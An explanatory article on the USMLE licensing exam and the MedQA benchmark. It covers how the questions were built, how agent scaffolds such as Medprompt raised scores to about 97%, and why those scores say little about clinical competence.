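# Medical licensing exam questions as a test of AI agents, and whether exam success predicts clinical competence

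## What are the licensing exam and MedQA?

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is the three-part exam that doctors with an MD must pass to practise in the United States. MedQA is a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of that exam. A group based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released it in 2020 as a hard problem for question-answering software. It has since become a standard benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing medical AI systems. The best systems now answer about 97% of the questions correctly.

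Those systems are language models, which predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. By repeating this step, they produce an answer, an explanation or one side of a conversation. An agent is a language model set up to take several steps before it answers, such as questioning a patient, calling a tool or ordering a test. In MedQA, the model receives a complete case and picks a lettered answer, so it doesn't need to do any of these things. People have long asked whether human candidates who do well on such questions will also be good at caring for patients. The sponsors of the licensing exam have changed their own approach to this question. They began requiring a test with actors playing patients in 2004 and permanently dropped it in 2021.

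### Steps 1, 2 CK and 3

The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) sponsor the exam. It began in 1992, and all 50 state medical boards accept it, according to a student brochure from the USMLE (2024). It has three parts, called Steps. Most students take Step 1 at the end of their second year of medical school and Step 2 before they graduate. Most doctors take Step 3 during residency, the supervised training that follows medical school, according to *The United States Medical Licensing Examination*, an overview in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*.

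Step 1 covers the basic science of how the body works, how diseases arise and how treatments act. It has about 280 questions and takes one eight-hour day. Some questions test only recall, but most require examinees to read graphs and tables, recognise normal and diseased specimens, or solve a problem, according to USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*. Test-makers use the word "item" for a question together with its options and official correct answer. Many items open with a vignette, a short written patient case that ends in a question.

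Step 2 CK (Clinical Knowledge) covers the care of patients under supervision, with at most 318 items in a nine-hour day. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content* lists 16–20% of items for diagnosis, 13–17% for laboratory and other diagnostic studies, 8–12% for drug treatment, and 0% for taking a history and examining a patient. Steps 1 and 3 test those last two skills instead, also mostly through written questions.

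Step 3 is a two-day exam for doctors about to practise without supervision. According to the USMLE (2026) notice on its new test software, examinees answer 232 multiple-choice items on the first day and 180 on the second, then complete 13 or 14 computer-based case simulations.

The simulations work differently from the items and are the part of the USMLE closest to what an agent does. According to USMLE's *Step 3 Common Questions*, the examinee plays a primary care physician with one patient and starts from a short history. The examinee types orders for tests, procedures and drugs onto an order sheet, with no list of answers to choose from, though the software offers matches once it recognises the first few characters. The examinee has to name a specific drug rather than a class such as "beta-blockers", but the software supplies the dose. Results come back and treatments start only when the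 examinee moves a simulated clock forward, and the clock can't be turned back. The patient may change because of the disease, the treatment or both, and may get worse even under ideal care. A case can span several weeks of simulated time within a limit of 10 or 20 real minutes.

Examinees typically need to answer about 60% of questions correctly to pass, and there is no quota of passes or failures, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*. The case simulations count towards the Step 3 result, but their weight is no greater than their share of the testing time. The 60% figure is approximate because versions of the exam differ slightly in difficulty. Statisticians adjust the results to put them on a common scale, on which the passing score is 218 for Step 2 CK and 200 for Step 3, according to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*. Step 1 has been pass/fail since January 2022. The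 passing score is low for the people who take the exam. First-time examinees from accredited American schools average about two standard deviations above it.

The questions are secret. According to the USMLE program, several hundred volunteer doctors, teachers and members of the public write and review them, and at least two expert committees go over each one. The program treats even memorising questions and writing them down afterwards as a violation of its rights. It is also tightening security by offering the Steps on fewer dates from 2028. Its sponsors cite threats to the validity of scores, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE Issues Letter to Address Transition to Designated Test Dates* (2026).

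### The clinical skills exam that ended

Until 2020, Step 2 had a second half called Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS). Students examined and diagnosed actors posing as patients, according to the Texas Medical Association's *USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam Eliminated*. Step 2 CS was an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners grade candidates on what they do.

*MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to recreate the exam for language models, describes how an encounter went. The student first read a few lines posted at the door, which might say that the patient was a 46-year-old man with chest pain and list his vital signs. The student therefore started with almost none of the facts that a written vignette contains. Inside, the student took a history, carried out a physical examination, and told the patient what might be wrong and what would happen next.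 The patient could ask a hard question at this point, such as whether he was going to die. Afterwards the student wrote a note with a list of possible diagnoses.

The sponsors suspended Step 2 CS in May 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and at first planned to bring back a better version within 12 to 18 months. On 26 January 2021 they dropped the plan. In their announcement (USMLE, 2021), they said that the simulations in Step 3 and extra communication material in Step 1 would still cover some of what the exam had tested, but conceded that these were no replacement. Later that year, in USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021), one official, David Johnson, mentioned the pandemic, the cost and doubts about the exam's value, and said that no single factor had decided the matter. The Texas Medical Association had wanted the exam dropped, partly because of the expense and travel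 it imposed on students. None of these reasons shows that written questions measure the same skills.

A doctor can now complete the USMLE without having to talk to a patient or an actor playing one. Medical schools and residency programs have to judge how well doctors talk with patients, and a language model that passes a written test has not been through either kind of training.

### How Jin and colleagues built MedQA

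*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA as a harder reading test for software, not as a way to certify it for clinical use. Comparable question sets at the time needed only school science, while questions from doctors' exams take years of study to answer. The team collected these questions in three languages: 34,251 from mainland China, 14,123 from Taiwan and 12,723 in English in the style of the USMLE. "MedQA" usually refers to the English part.

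The paper describes its questions as coming from real exams and mock tests, all freely accessible online. According to its appendix, the team scraped the English questions from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that help students prepare for the USMLE. The set includes some sample items that the USMLE program has made public, but the great majority came from preparation sites. This affects the questions' quality as well as what they should be called. The committees that vet the real exam did not vet most MedQA items, and some of those items have flaws, which start to matter when scores approach the maximum.

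The team removed duplicates, shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from every English question. They said the deletion was meant to keep the set within fair use under copyright law. It also made the test slightly easier, because a blind guess among four options instead of five is right 25% of the time rather than 20%. They then split the questions at random into 10,178 for training a system, 1,272 for tuning it and 1,273 for the final test. Published MedQA scores are normally based on those 1,273 test questions. Because the split was random, the training and test questions share the same sources and writing style.

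Jin and colleagues sampled 100 of the English questions. Of these, 98 described a patient and then asked for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment, the next test, the mechanism or the probable outcome. The other two asked for a single fact. Patient cases were less common in the mainland Chinese part (25 in 100) and the Taiwanese part (31 in 100). The English questions average about 117 words and symbols, and their answer options average fewer than four.

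Many of the cases require two steps of reasoning. In one, a 57-year-old man has weakness on his right side. His forearm is wasted and has weak reflexes, while his leg is stiff and his foot has an abnormal reflex. This combination points to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. ALS is not among the options, so the examinee has to make the diagnosis and then pick SOD1, a gene whose mutations can cause the disease.

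The original test was open-book. Jin and colleagues supplied 18 medical textbooks, and two doctors judged that these held enough information to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions. One program searched for relevant passages, and a second read them and chose an option. In 2020, the best combination of programs scored 36.7% on the English test questions. The main problem was the search. For 68 of 100 sampled questions, the 25 top-ranked passages held nothing useful, because each matched a fragment of the case but not its main point.

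Jin and colleagues gave no human score for comparison because, they said, human results vary too much, with the best medical students getting nearly full marks and the weakest failing. That is a fair description of examinees, but they could have reported the spread. Without a human score, people still tend to compare MedQA scores with the real exam's 60% pass mark, though nobody has shown that 60% on one is equivalent to 60% on the other.

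### A worked example: the man with painful urination

The first example in the paper describes a 27-year-old man who comes to urgent care after three days of pain when urinating, which he has never had before. He has seen no blood in his urine and has no pelvic pain. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but on a recent trip to Cancun he had unprotected sex with someone he met in a bar. He has type 1 diabetes, controlled with an insulin pump, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His temperature is 99 °F, and his blood pressure and pulse are unremarkable. He has no sores, rash or tenderness over the kidneys. His urine contains no blood, sugar, ketones or protein, but it tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from white blood cells, and microscopy shows a moderate number of those cells. A urine culture is negative. The examinee must choose the most likely cause from four options: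 *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis or *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis.

The answer is chlamydia. White cells in the urine mean inflammation somewhere in the urinary tract. A negative culture makes the common bacterial infections unlikely, whereas chlamydia lives inside cells and does not grow in a routine culture. The night in Cancun supplies the exposure. The other options fall away quickly. Early syphilis would more likely show as a sore, and there is none. Tuberculosis can also put white cells in the urine without a positive routine culture, but three days of pain and no other sign of it make a poor fit. The mother's arthritis seems to be there to make lupus tempting. Jin and colleagues found the supporting passage in *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook: at least a third of men with this infection have no evident urethritis,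 and such men generally have white cells in the urine and a positive esterase test. (The fit is a little loose, since this man does have a symptom.)

The question is reasonable and takes knowledge to answer correctly, but it gives the examinee most of what a doctor would have to find out during the visit.

Someone had already gathered the facts. The man first said "we always use condoms," which made infection seem unlikely. He mentioned the unprotected sex, the decisive fact, only when a clinician asked about travel. A clinician who stopped at his first answer would have missed it. Someone also checked for sores and kidney tenderness, ordered the urine tests and waited for the culture, which usually takes a day or more.

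Someone had also selected the details in the vignette. A real patient might have talked about his back, his new job or the food in Mexico. The vignette includes a few false leads, such as the diabetes and the mother's arthritis, but almost every other line helps to confirm or exclude an option. The list of options narrows the possibilities further. It doesn't include gonorrhoea, which a doctor would normally test for alongside chlamydia, though the random deletion may have removed it.

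Much of the information in the question has already been interpreted. "No costovertebral tenderness" is a conclusion an examiner reached by tapping on the patient's back, and the moderate number of white cells is someone's reading of a slide. The examinee never has to consider whether the sample was contaminated or the physical examination was careless.

The question also ends once the test-taker picks an answer. In a clinic, the doctor would then confirm the infection with a specific test, treat it, and have a delicate conversation about the girlfriend, who may need treatment too. The item is still a fair exam question, since examiners deliberately isolate one skill so that they can score it, but the score doesn't measure how well someone would handle the whole visit.

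Some MedQA items ask what to do next, and these look closer to practice. In one, a 67-year-old man who has smoked since he was 20 comes to a new clinic feeling well, and the examinee must choose a test for him. The answer is an abdominal ultrasound, presumably to look for a swollen aorta. But the examinee picks the test from a list of five and never sees the result.

### Why answering sample questions is not passing the USMLE

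In early 2023 news outlets announced that ChatGPT had passed the licensing exam. One basis for the claim was *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), which reported results at or near the passing threshold on all three Steps. The USMLE program (2023) replied within days that the evidence did not support the claim. Five employees of the NBME gave a fuller answer in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), published in *Academic Medicine*. The NBME co-sponsors the exam and has an interest in its standing, but others can check the facts behind the employees' argument.

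No AI system in these studies had taken a real USMLE, because the exam is not available to outside researchers. Kung's group used public sample questions and excluded replies in which ChatGPT gave no definite answer. ChatGPT got 55.1%, 59.1% and 60.9% of the remaining questions right on the three Steps. If the excluded replies are counted as wrong, as missing answers are on the real exam, the scores fall to 36.1%, 56.9% and 54.9%, all below the approximate pass mark.

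Yaneva and colleagues then gave ChatGPT (version 3.5) all 377 public sample items, three times each, and scored its answers the way the exam is scored. It got 61–64% on Step 1, 68–72% on Step 2 CK and 58–64% on Step 3. On 76 items, a fifth of the total, it was right in some runs and wrong in others. They concluded only that these results were consistent with passing the multiple-choice part of Steps 1 and 2 CK. The sample sets are much shorter than a real form, and the program controls their difficulty less strictly. The Step 3 set is noticeably easier than the real exam and leaves out the case simulations. MedQA is even less comparable to the real exam, since most of its items never appeared on a USMLE form and nobody has matched their difficulty to one.

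The concern that MedQA is easier than the real exam was serious when a model scored 60%, but it matters much less now. It is hard to believe that a model with 97% on MedQA would fall below 60% on a real form's written questions because the form was a bit harder. The missing content still matters, whatever the score. MedQA is text only, whereas about 14% of the public sample items include a picture, a graph or other non-text material, and the real exam also plays heart sounds. Dropping such items reduces coverage of particular subjects, including radiology, dermatology, cardiology and biostatistics. Many models can now read images and may handle such items well, but MedQA doesn't test this. It also doesn't measure performance on the exam's case simulations, where the examinee has to decide what to find out and when.

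Yaneva and colleagues also note that passing the USMLE is not enough to become a doctor. A candidate must complete medical school and a residency, and show there a range of abilities that safe care requires but the exam does not test.

### Miller's pyramid

Miller's pyramid is a standard way for medical teachers to describe what the exam does not test. In 1990 the psychologist George Miller argued that medical schools relied too much on testing what students knew and too little on testing how they would behave in a real consultation. He divided clinical competence into four levels. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) matches the levels to kinds of test, and the table adds where American licensing and MedQA fall.

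| Level | What the candidate does | Usual kind of test | In American licensing and MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Recalls facts | Simple multiple-choice questions | Some USMLE items; about 2 in 100 MedQA items |
| Knows how | Applies facts to a case on paper | Longer multiple-choice questions, problem-solving exercises, essays | Most USMLE items; about 98 in 100 MedQA items |
| Shows how | Performs in a staged encounter | Actors playing patients, OSCEs | Step 2 CS, until 2020 |
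| Does | Cares for real patients day to day | Observation at work | Residency |

The two lower levels concern thinking, and the two upper levels concern behaviour. Yao and colleagues likewise put multiple-choice benchmarks such as MedQA on the lower two and OSCEs on the third. The painful-urination item clearly tests "knows how", because the examinee applies knowledge to a patient, but the patient is only a complete written description. The Step 3 simulations are harder to place because they require decisions over time, which is more than "knows how" usually means, but don't require the examinee to speak to or touch a patient.

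Miller's levels describe people, and inferring a higher level from a lower one relies on what people have in common. A student who can reason well through a case on paper has normally also spent months on the wards, so a good written result is some indirect evidence of the student's other clinical abilities. A language model may reach the same answer in a different way. Yaneva and colleagues found a hint of this when they checked whether the questions that medical students found hard were also hard for ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.22 on Step 1, 0.23 on Step 2 CK and 0.03 on Step 3, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no match. The study tested only one model, now long out of date, on a few hundred questions, but it is still a reason not to assume that a score means the same thing for a model as for a student.

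## How are agents tested on MedQA, and how did scores reach 97%?

The simplest MedQA test uses a short program, with no agent, to send each question to a model, find the answer letter in the reply and compare it with the official answer. Researchers began building agents for the test because the same model scored higher when it was given solved examples, answered several times or could look things up. The prompts, tools and control code that provide these aids are called a scaffold. Scaffolds produced the record scores of 2023 and early 2024, but newer models have since passed those scores with a plain prompt.

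### One question through a test run

The program first pastes the case of the man with painful urination and the four options into a prompt, the text the model receives. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) published their prompts in *From Medprompt to o1*. The simplest has one line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then the question, the options and a space for the answer. A longer one describes the questions as licensing-exam level and includes instructions to think deeply and reply with only a letter. Researchers call a prompt without solved examples "zero-shot" and one with five "five-shot".

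The model then writes its reply. Most models do better if they write out their reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. Here the model might write that white cells with a negative culture suggest chlamydia, check this against the night in Cancun, and then give a letter. Users had to ask older models to do this. OpenAI trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason before every answer, and keeps most of that reasoning hidden. The wording of the prompt still matters. Nori and colleagues compared a prompt that described an emergency with one that told the model to take all the time it needed and added, "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." The unhurried prompt produced longer reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with length.

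Next the program has to find the answer in the reply, which can be hard. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. In early trials their software marked correct answers wrong because the models had formatted them badly. Small models and models with extra medical training did this most, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for something concise. The team's final program removes leftover reasoning and looks for a lone letter. If it finds none, it looks in turn for a letter followed by the option's text, a letter near a phrase such as "the answer is", a letter near the end of the reply, and the exact wording of an option. It tries to ignore phrases like "not C". It still marks a reply wrong if the right answer appears only in the middle of a paragraph, or if the model writes the wrong letter next to the right text.

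A model's score is the fraction of the 1,273 questions for which it picks the official answer. Every wrong answer scores zero, whether it is a sensible second choice or a dangerous one.

A model's output is partly random, so a second run can give a different score. Nori and colleagues ran each o1-preview test three times and reported the average and the spread. Warner and colleagues also ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times, shuffling the options in the second and third runs. This shuffling changed the scores, mostly those of smaller models.

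### What a leaderboard score can hide

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, runs a widely used leaderboard, *MedQA*, that lists results for 95 models and settings. Cohere's Command R+ is last with 2.65%. Blind guessing would give about 25%, so ignorance of medicine can't explain this result. Vals AI says that Command R+ struggled to give its answer in the required form and sometimes left out the letter. That is probably most of the explanation, but Vals AI also says that it used a script to pick up other common formats and checked the remaining replies by hand, which should have recovered many of the correct answers. The score is useless as a measure of what Command R+ knows.

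There may be other cases like this higher up the table. Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.30%, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model from the same developer, scored 62.61%. Vals does not explain the difference.

The choice of questions is another problem. Vals drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA, but the official test set has only 1,273, so at least 727 must have come from the training and tuning sets. Developers are allowed to train on the training questions, and some have.

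Vals also wrote versions of each question with racial stereotypes inserted, to see whether the stereotypes would mislead the models. The headline scores may mix results from the original and altered versions, but Vals does not explain how it calculated them. A score on exactly 2,000 questions has to be a multiple of 0.05 percentage points, and the top score, 96.52%, isn't one.

These choices affect scores. Nori and colleagues measured o1-preview at 96.0%, while Vals measured it at 93.01%, a gap larger than the one between first and twenty-second place on the Vals table. Two MedQA scores are therefore comparable only if the same people tested both models in the same way. A difference of two or three points between separate reports may come entirely from how the models were tested.

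### Medprompt: examples, reasoning and votes

The best-documented scaffold is Medprompt, which Nori, Lee and colleagues built around OpenAI's GPT-4 and described in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). With the same underlying model, the MedQA score rose from 81.4% using five fixed examples in the prompt to 90.2% using Medprompt.

In Medprompt's preparation stage, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each MedQA training question. The program discards examples with wrong answers, on the assumption that their reasoning is unreliable. Some faulty examples survive because bad reasoning can still reach a right answer. A second, smaller model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

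When a test question arrives, the program computes its embedding too and looks for the closest training questions. If v is the embedding of the test question and w that of a training question, the distance between them is

distance = 1 − (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

This is zero when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The program puts the five closest questions into the prompt, with their answers and GPT-4's own reasoning. For the man with painful urination, these would probably be questions about other patients with urinary or sexually transmitted infections. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time because their position can affect which one a model picks. The program takes the most common answer.

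Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a question. If it picks the right option 80% of the time, at least three attempts will be right about 94% of the time. If it picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option otherwise, at least three will be right only about 16% of the time.

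Nori and colleagues added the techniques one at a time to measure what each contributed. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, and worked examples and shuffled voting added 2.2 points each. They call these figures approximate because adding the techniques in another order would have divided the credit differently. With the same kind of prompt and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% using its own explanations and 83.8% using explanations that clinicians had written for an earlier Google system. GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps, which may be why they worked better.

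To avoid tuning the method to the test, the team also set aside a random fifth of each benchmark and did not look at it until the end. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Medprompt scored 91.3% on these hidden questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had not overfitted the prompts. This check can't show whether the questions were in GPT-4's original training data.

Medprompt is best seen as a general exam technique. Nothing in it is specific to medicine, and it raised scores by a similar amount on exams in law, accounting, philosophy and other subjects. It needs a large supply of solved questions from the same source as the test. MedQA provides these, but few of a clinic's past cases are written as four-option questions with an official answer.

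### Looking things up

MedQA began as an open-book test, and the weak point of the 2020 programs was search. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) described a much better way to use search. Google's researchers created Med-Gemini by training a Gemini model further on MedQA's training questions, including examples of how to reason from search results.

Med-Gemini searches the web only when it is unsure. It first answers the question several times, and the program measures how far the answers disagree using Shannon entropy:

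H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attempts that chose option i. If all the attempts agree, H is zero. If five attempts split three to two, H is about 0.97 (with logarithms to base 2), close to the maximum for two options. The program accepts the majority answer if H is below a set threshold. Otherwise, the model reads its conflicting answers and writes three search queries meant to settle the disagreement. The program adds the search results to the prompt and starts again, for up to four rounds.

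The score rose with each round of search, from 87.2% to 91.1%. That is a useful gain for a model that was already strong for its time, and the method resembles what a careful doctor does with an unfamiliar case. It is less clear how much of the gain came from medical reference material, because MedQA's questions came from freely accessible websites and an open web search could in principle find the question itself.

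### Models that debate

A third approach has copies of a model act as a medical team. In *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), the model reads the question and names five relevant specialties, plus two more that suit the answer options. It then writes an analysis in the role of each specialist and combines these into a report. The specialists vote on the report, and if any of them objects, the model revises it, for up to five rounds. In a final call, the model reads the report and picks an answer.

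Using GPT-4, MedAgents scored 83.7% on a random sample of 300 MedQA questions, compared with 73.0% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. That baseline was low, since Nori and colleagues list GPT-4 at 78.9% with a plain prompt on the full test. In Tang's experiment, GPT-4 with worked examples, written reasoning and simple voting reached 82.9%, two or three questions fewer than MedAgents. In a separate breakdown, accuracy was 55% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 62% after adding the specialists' analyses, 65% with the report and 67% with the rounds of voting and revision. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model analyze the case as several specialists, while voting and revision added two points.

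Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MDAgents*, argued that simple questions don't need a group of models. In their scaffold, a moderator rates each question's complexity as low, moderate or high. A single model answers the simple questions. A group of specialists discusses the moderate ones, with feedback from the moderator if they disagree. For the most complex questions, a series of teams write reports that a final model reads. GPT-4 scored 88.7% this way, compared with 83.9% using written reasoning and voting.

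Kim and colleagues also re-ran rival scaffolds. They got 79.1% from MedAgents and 82.4% from Medprompt, below the 83.7% and 90.2% that the inventors had reported. Results varied by 4.0 points either way for MDAgents and 7.4 for MedAgents. These gaps and this variation make it hard to conclude that debate beats Medprompt. Groups of models can even score lower than one model alone. AutoGen and DyLAN, two other methods that combined different models, scored 60.6% and 64.2%, while GPT-4 alone with a plain prompt scored 75.0%.

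Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, reported the highest figures for a debating group. Their "council" has five copies of GPT-4 and a facilitator. If the five disagree, the facilitator summarises their reasons, writes a question about the point in dispute and asks everyone to answer again, repeating this until all five agree. One item was about a woman who lies down after standing. Three members said that certain pressure sensors near the heart and in the neck would all become more active, while two had doubts about the neck sensors. The facilitator asked whether the body's success in keeping blood pressure steady would reduce the neck sensors' activity.

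The council was right on 97% of Step 1 questions, 93% of Step 2 CK questions and 94% of Step 3 questions. These were 325 official USMLE sample items without images or tables, not MedQA questions, so this 97% is separate from the MedQA record. When the members first disagreed and the majority was wrong, discussion corrected the answer 53% of the time. A change from wrong to right was about five times as likely as the reverse, but there were few such cases, so the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 22.8. Discussion probably improves on a simple vote, but the study doesn't show by how much.

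All these agents receive the whole case at the start, as a plain model does. MedAgents chooses two of its specialists based on the answer options. Med-Gemini can search for facts about chlamydia, but it can't ask the man whether he has travelled. A high MedQA score is therefore evidence about the same skill in an agent as in a plain model.

### What scaffolds add to a strong model

In 2024 Nori and colleagues tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. The model scored 96.0% with a plain prompt and no examples, nearly six points above GPT-4 with the full Medprompt scaffold, and at a lower cost. It had been trained to do the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 was prompted to do.

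Giving o1-preview five solved questions lowered its MedQA score, perhaps because the extra material distracted it. A more carefully written prompt helped slightly. Voting was the only technique that helped on every benchmark tested, but it is expensive, since five votes mean paying for five answers. Running the whole MedQA test cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few examples (88% accuracy), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with o1-preview and five votes (96%). The $500 setup also used a better model, so these figures don't show the cost of voting alone.

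That experiment tested examples, prompts and votes, but not web search or debate. Search and debate may still help strong models on harder problems, where the model lacks a fact or has missed a possibility. MedQA is no longer a good test of this, because a model at 96% gets only about 51 questions wrong, and some of those questions are faulty.

### From 36.7% to 97.4%

| Date | System | MedQA score | How it answered |
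|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT with textbook search | 36.7% | Picked an option after reading retrieved passages |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | 67.6% | Worked examples, written reasoning, voting |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 81.4% | Five fixed examples |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 86.5% | Extra medical training and a multi-stage prompt |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% | Chosen examples, own reasoning, shuffled votes |
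| April 2024 | Med-Gemini (Google) | 91.1% | Extra training and web search when unsure |
| November 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | Plain prompt |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 97.4% | Reported in a comparison in *Nature Medicine* |

The table mixes different scaffolds and research teams, so small gains mean little. The large gains came mostly from better general models. Flan-PaLM nearly doubled the 2020 score. Extra medical training put Med-PaLM 2 ahead of GPT-4 for a few months, until GPT-4 with Medprompt overtook it without such training. A year later, o1-preview cut the remaining errors by more than half without medical specialisation or a scaffold.

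The score then almost stopped rising. It had risen by 30.9 points between 2020 and the end of 2022, compared with 1.4 points between late 2024 and 2026. Models improved greatly in other ways over those last two years, but MedQA had become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

Vals AI archived its MedQA leaderboard for this reason and no longer tests new models on it. In the final table, dated 16 April 2026, o1, one of the oldest reasoning models on the list, is first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. GPT 5 Mini, a small and cheap model, scored 96.06%, ahead of the newer and larger GPT 5.2 at 94.13%. Few people would choose between these models based on these scores. Vals says that almost all recent models score above 95%. This slightly overstates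 the results, since only 13 entries do and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 92.06%, but the conclusion holds for the top of the table.

MedQA can still distinguish between weaker models, so it has some use for choosing among them. The models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged about 78%, and many were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

### How much of a difference is chance?

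MedQA's 1,273 test questions are a sample of the questions that someone could have written. Another sample of the same difficulty would give a slightly different score. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a model that scores 95%:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273) ≈ 0.012

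A score of 95% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.2 points, or 15 questions. For a score of 96.5% on 2,000 questions, the margin is about plus or minus 0.8 points. The top ten models on the Vals table span only 0.64 points, so their order is largely due to chance.

The same calculation makes some of the earlier results less conclusive. Med-Gemini's record beat Medprompt's by 0.9 points, but the interval around each score is about 1.6 points either way. For MedAgents, which was tested on 300 questions, the interval is about 4.2 points either way.

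Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than these intervals suggest, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two models differ on 30 questions, with one right on 19 and the other right on 11. The first model leads by eight questions, or 0.6 percentage points. If the models were equally good, a lead at least that large would still appear about one time in five. Leaderboards rarely publish the question-by-question results needed for this comparison.

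These formulas account only for sampling error. They assume that every official answer is correct, and they don't cover changes in the prompt or in how the program extracts the answer from the reply. The o1-preview scores show that such changes can affect results more than sampling error does.

### Questions with no good answer

Some MedQA questions can't be answered properly because they refer to material that is missing. A practising physician who reviewed samples from several benchmarks for Warner and colleagues picked out three such questions in MedQA. One, about a young woman's nails, refers to a missing photograph. Another refers to a missing summary of a study. The third describes a 63-year-old man with chest pain, a fast irregular pulse and very low blood pressure, and refers to a missing ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The review gives only examples, so it doesn't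 show how common such questions are.

The best source for an estimate of how many questions are flawed is *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*. Google's researchers recruited 18 American primary care physicians to review the whole test set, with at least three doctors for each question. Each doctor first answered the question and noted whether anything was missing, then saw the official answer and could change their mind. The researchers counted a question as flawed if three doctors all agreed that it was, and averaged the results over many random groups of three drawn from the available ratings. By this measure, 3.8% of questions lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% had more than one good answer.

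If those groups don't overlap, 7.4% of the test, or about 94 questions, is flawed. The best models score well above the 92.6% that is sound. A model that scored 97.4% on the standard test would make only 33 mistakes. Even if all of them fell on flawed questions, the model would still have matched the official answer on 61 of the 94, compared with about 24 for blind guessing.

Agents can score highly despite the flawed questions because many of those questions still have a guessable answer. The man with the missing ECG, for example, has a dangerously fast rhythm and collapsing blood pressure. Such patients usually need an electric shock to restore the rhythm, so a good student could pick that answer without the tracing. Med-Gemini's score rose only from 91.1% to 91.8% when the researchers removed the questions with missing information or wrong answers. Those figures imply that it matched the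 official answer on about 80% of the removed questions.

The doctors may also have rejected some good questions. They were generalists answering questions on every specialty, and they spent a little over four minutes per question on average. Their choices overlapped only about 50% of the time before they saw the official answers, and about 75% afterwards. If rejecting a question had required a majority vote instead of a unanimous one, up to 20.9% of the test would have been removed. The share of flawed questions is therefore quite uncertain, and 92.6% is not a firm upper limit on scores.

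If 2.9% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97.1%. To reach 97.4%, a model would have to match at least four of the wrong answers. It could do so by chance, by learning the habits of question writers, or by having seen the official answers in training. The gap between the two scores is too small, and the 2.9% estimate too rough, to show that any particular model has done this. But near the top of the scale, a gain of a few questions could come as easily from matching wrong answers as from knowing more medicine.

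## Do high scores come from medical reasoning or from cues in the questions?

A model can reach the official answer to a MedQA question in at least three ways. It can apply medical knowledge to the case, remember the question from its training data (a problem researchers call contamination), or follow cues in the options or wording that point to the answer regardless of the medical content. Memory or cues may help explain why Med-Gemini matched the official answer on most flawed questions. Researchers try to separate these explanations by altering questions and measuring how far scores fall.

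### What each explanation predicts

A model could reach the right answer for the man with painful urination in different ways. A model that applies knowledge infers chlamydia from the white cells, the negative culture and the night in Cancun. A model that relies on memory links the Cancun story to the word "chlamydia", or just to the answer's letter, because the two appeared together in its training data. A model that relies on cues might choose chlamydia because it is the more common of the two sexually transmitted infections among the four options. All three score the same on the original question, but they should respond differently when the question is changed.

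| Change to the question | If the model applies knowledge | If it remembers the question | If it follows cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the options | No fall | Fall if it remembers the letter, none if it remembers the answer's text | Fall if position was the cue |
| Reword the case, or swap a drug's brand name for its generic name | No fall | Possible fall | Fall if the wording was the cue |
| Replace the right option with "none of the other answers" | Small fall | Large fall | Large fall |
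| Remove a picture that the question depends on | Fall to the level of guessing | Little fall | Partial fall |
| Ask the question without options | Some fall | Little fall | Large fall |

No single change to the questions can separate the effects of medical knowledge, memorized answers and cues. Replacing the right option, for instance, makes both memory and cues unhelpful, so it can't show which of the two a model was using. A model may also use knowledge on one question and a cue on the next.

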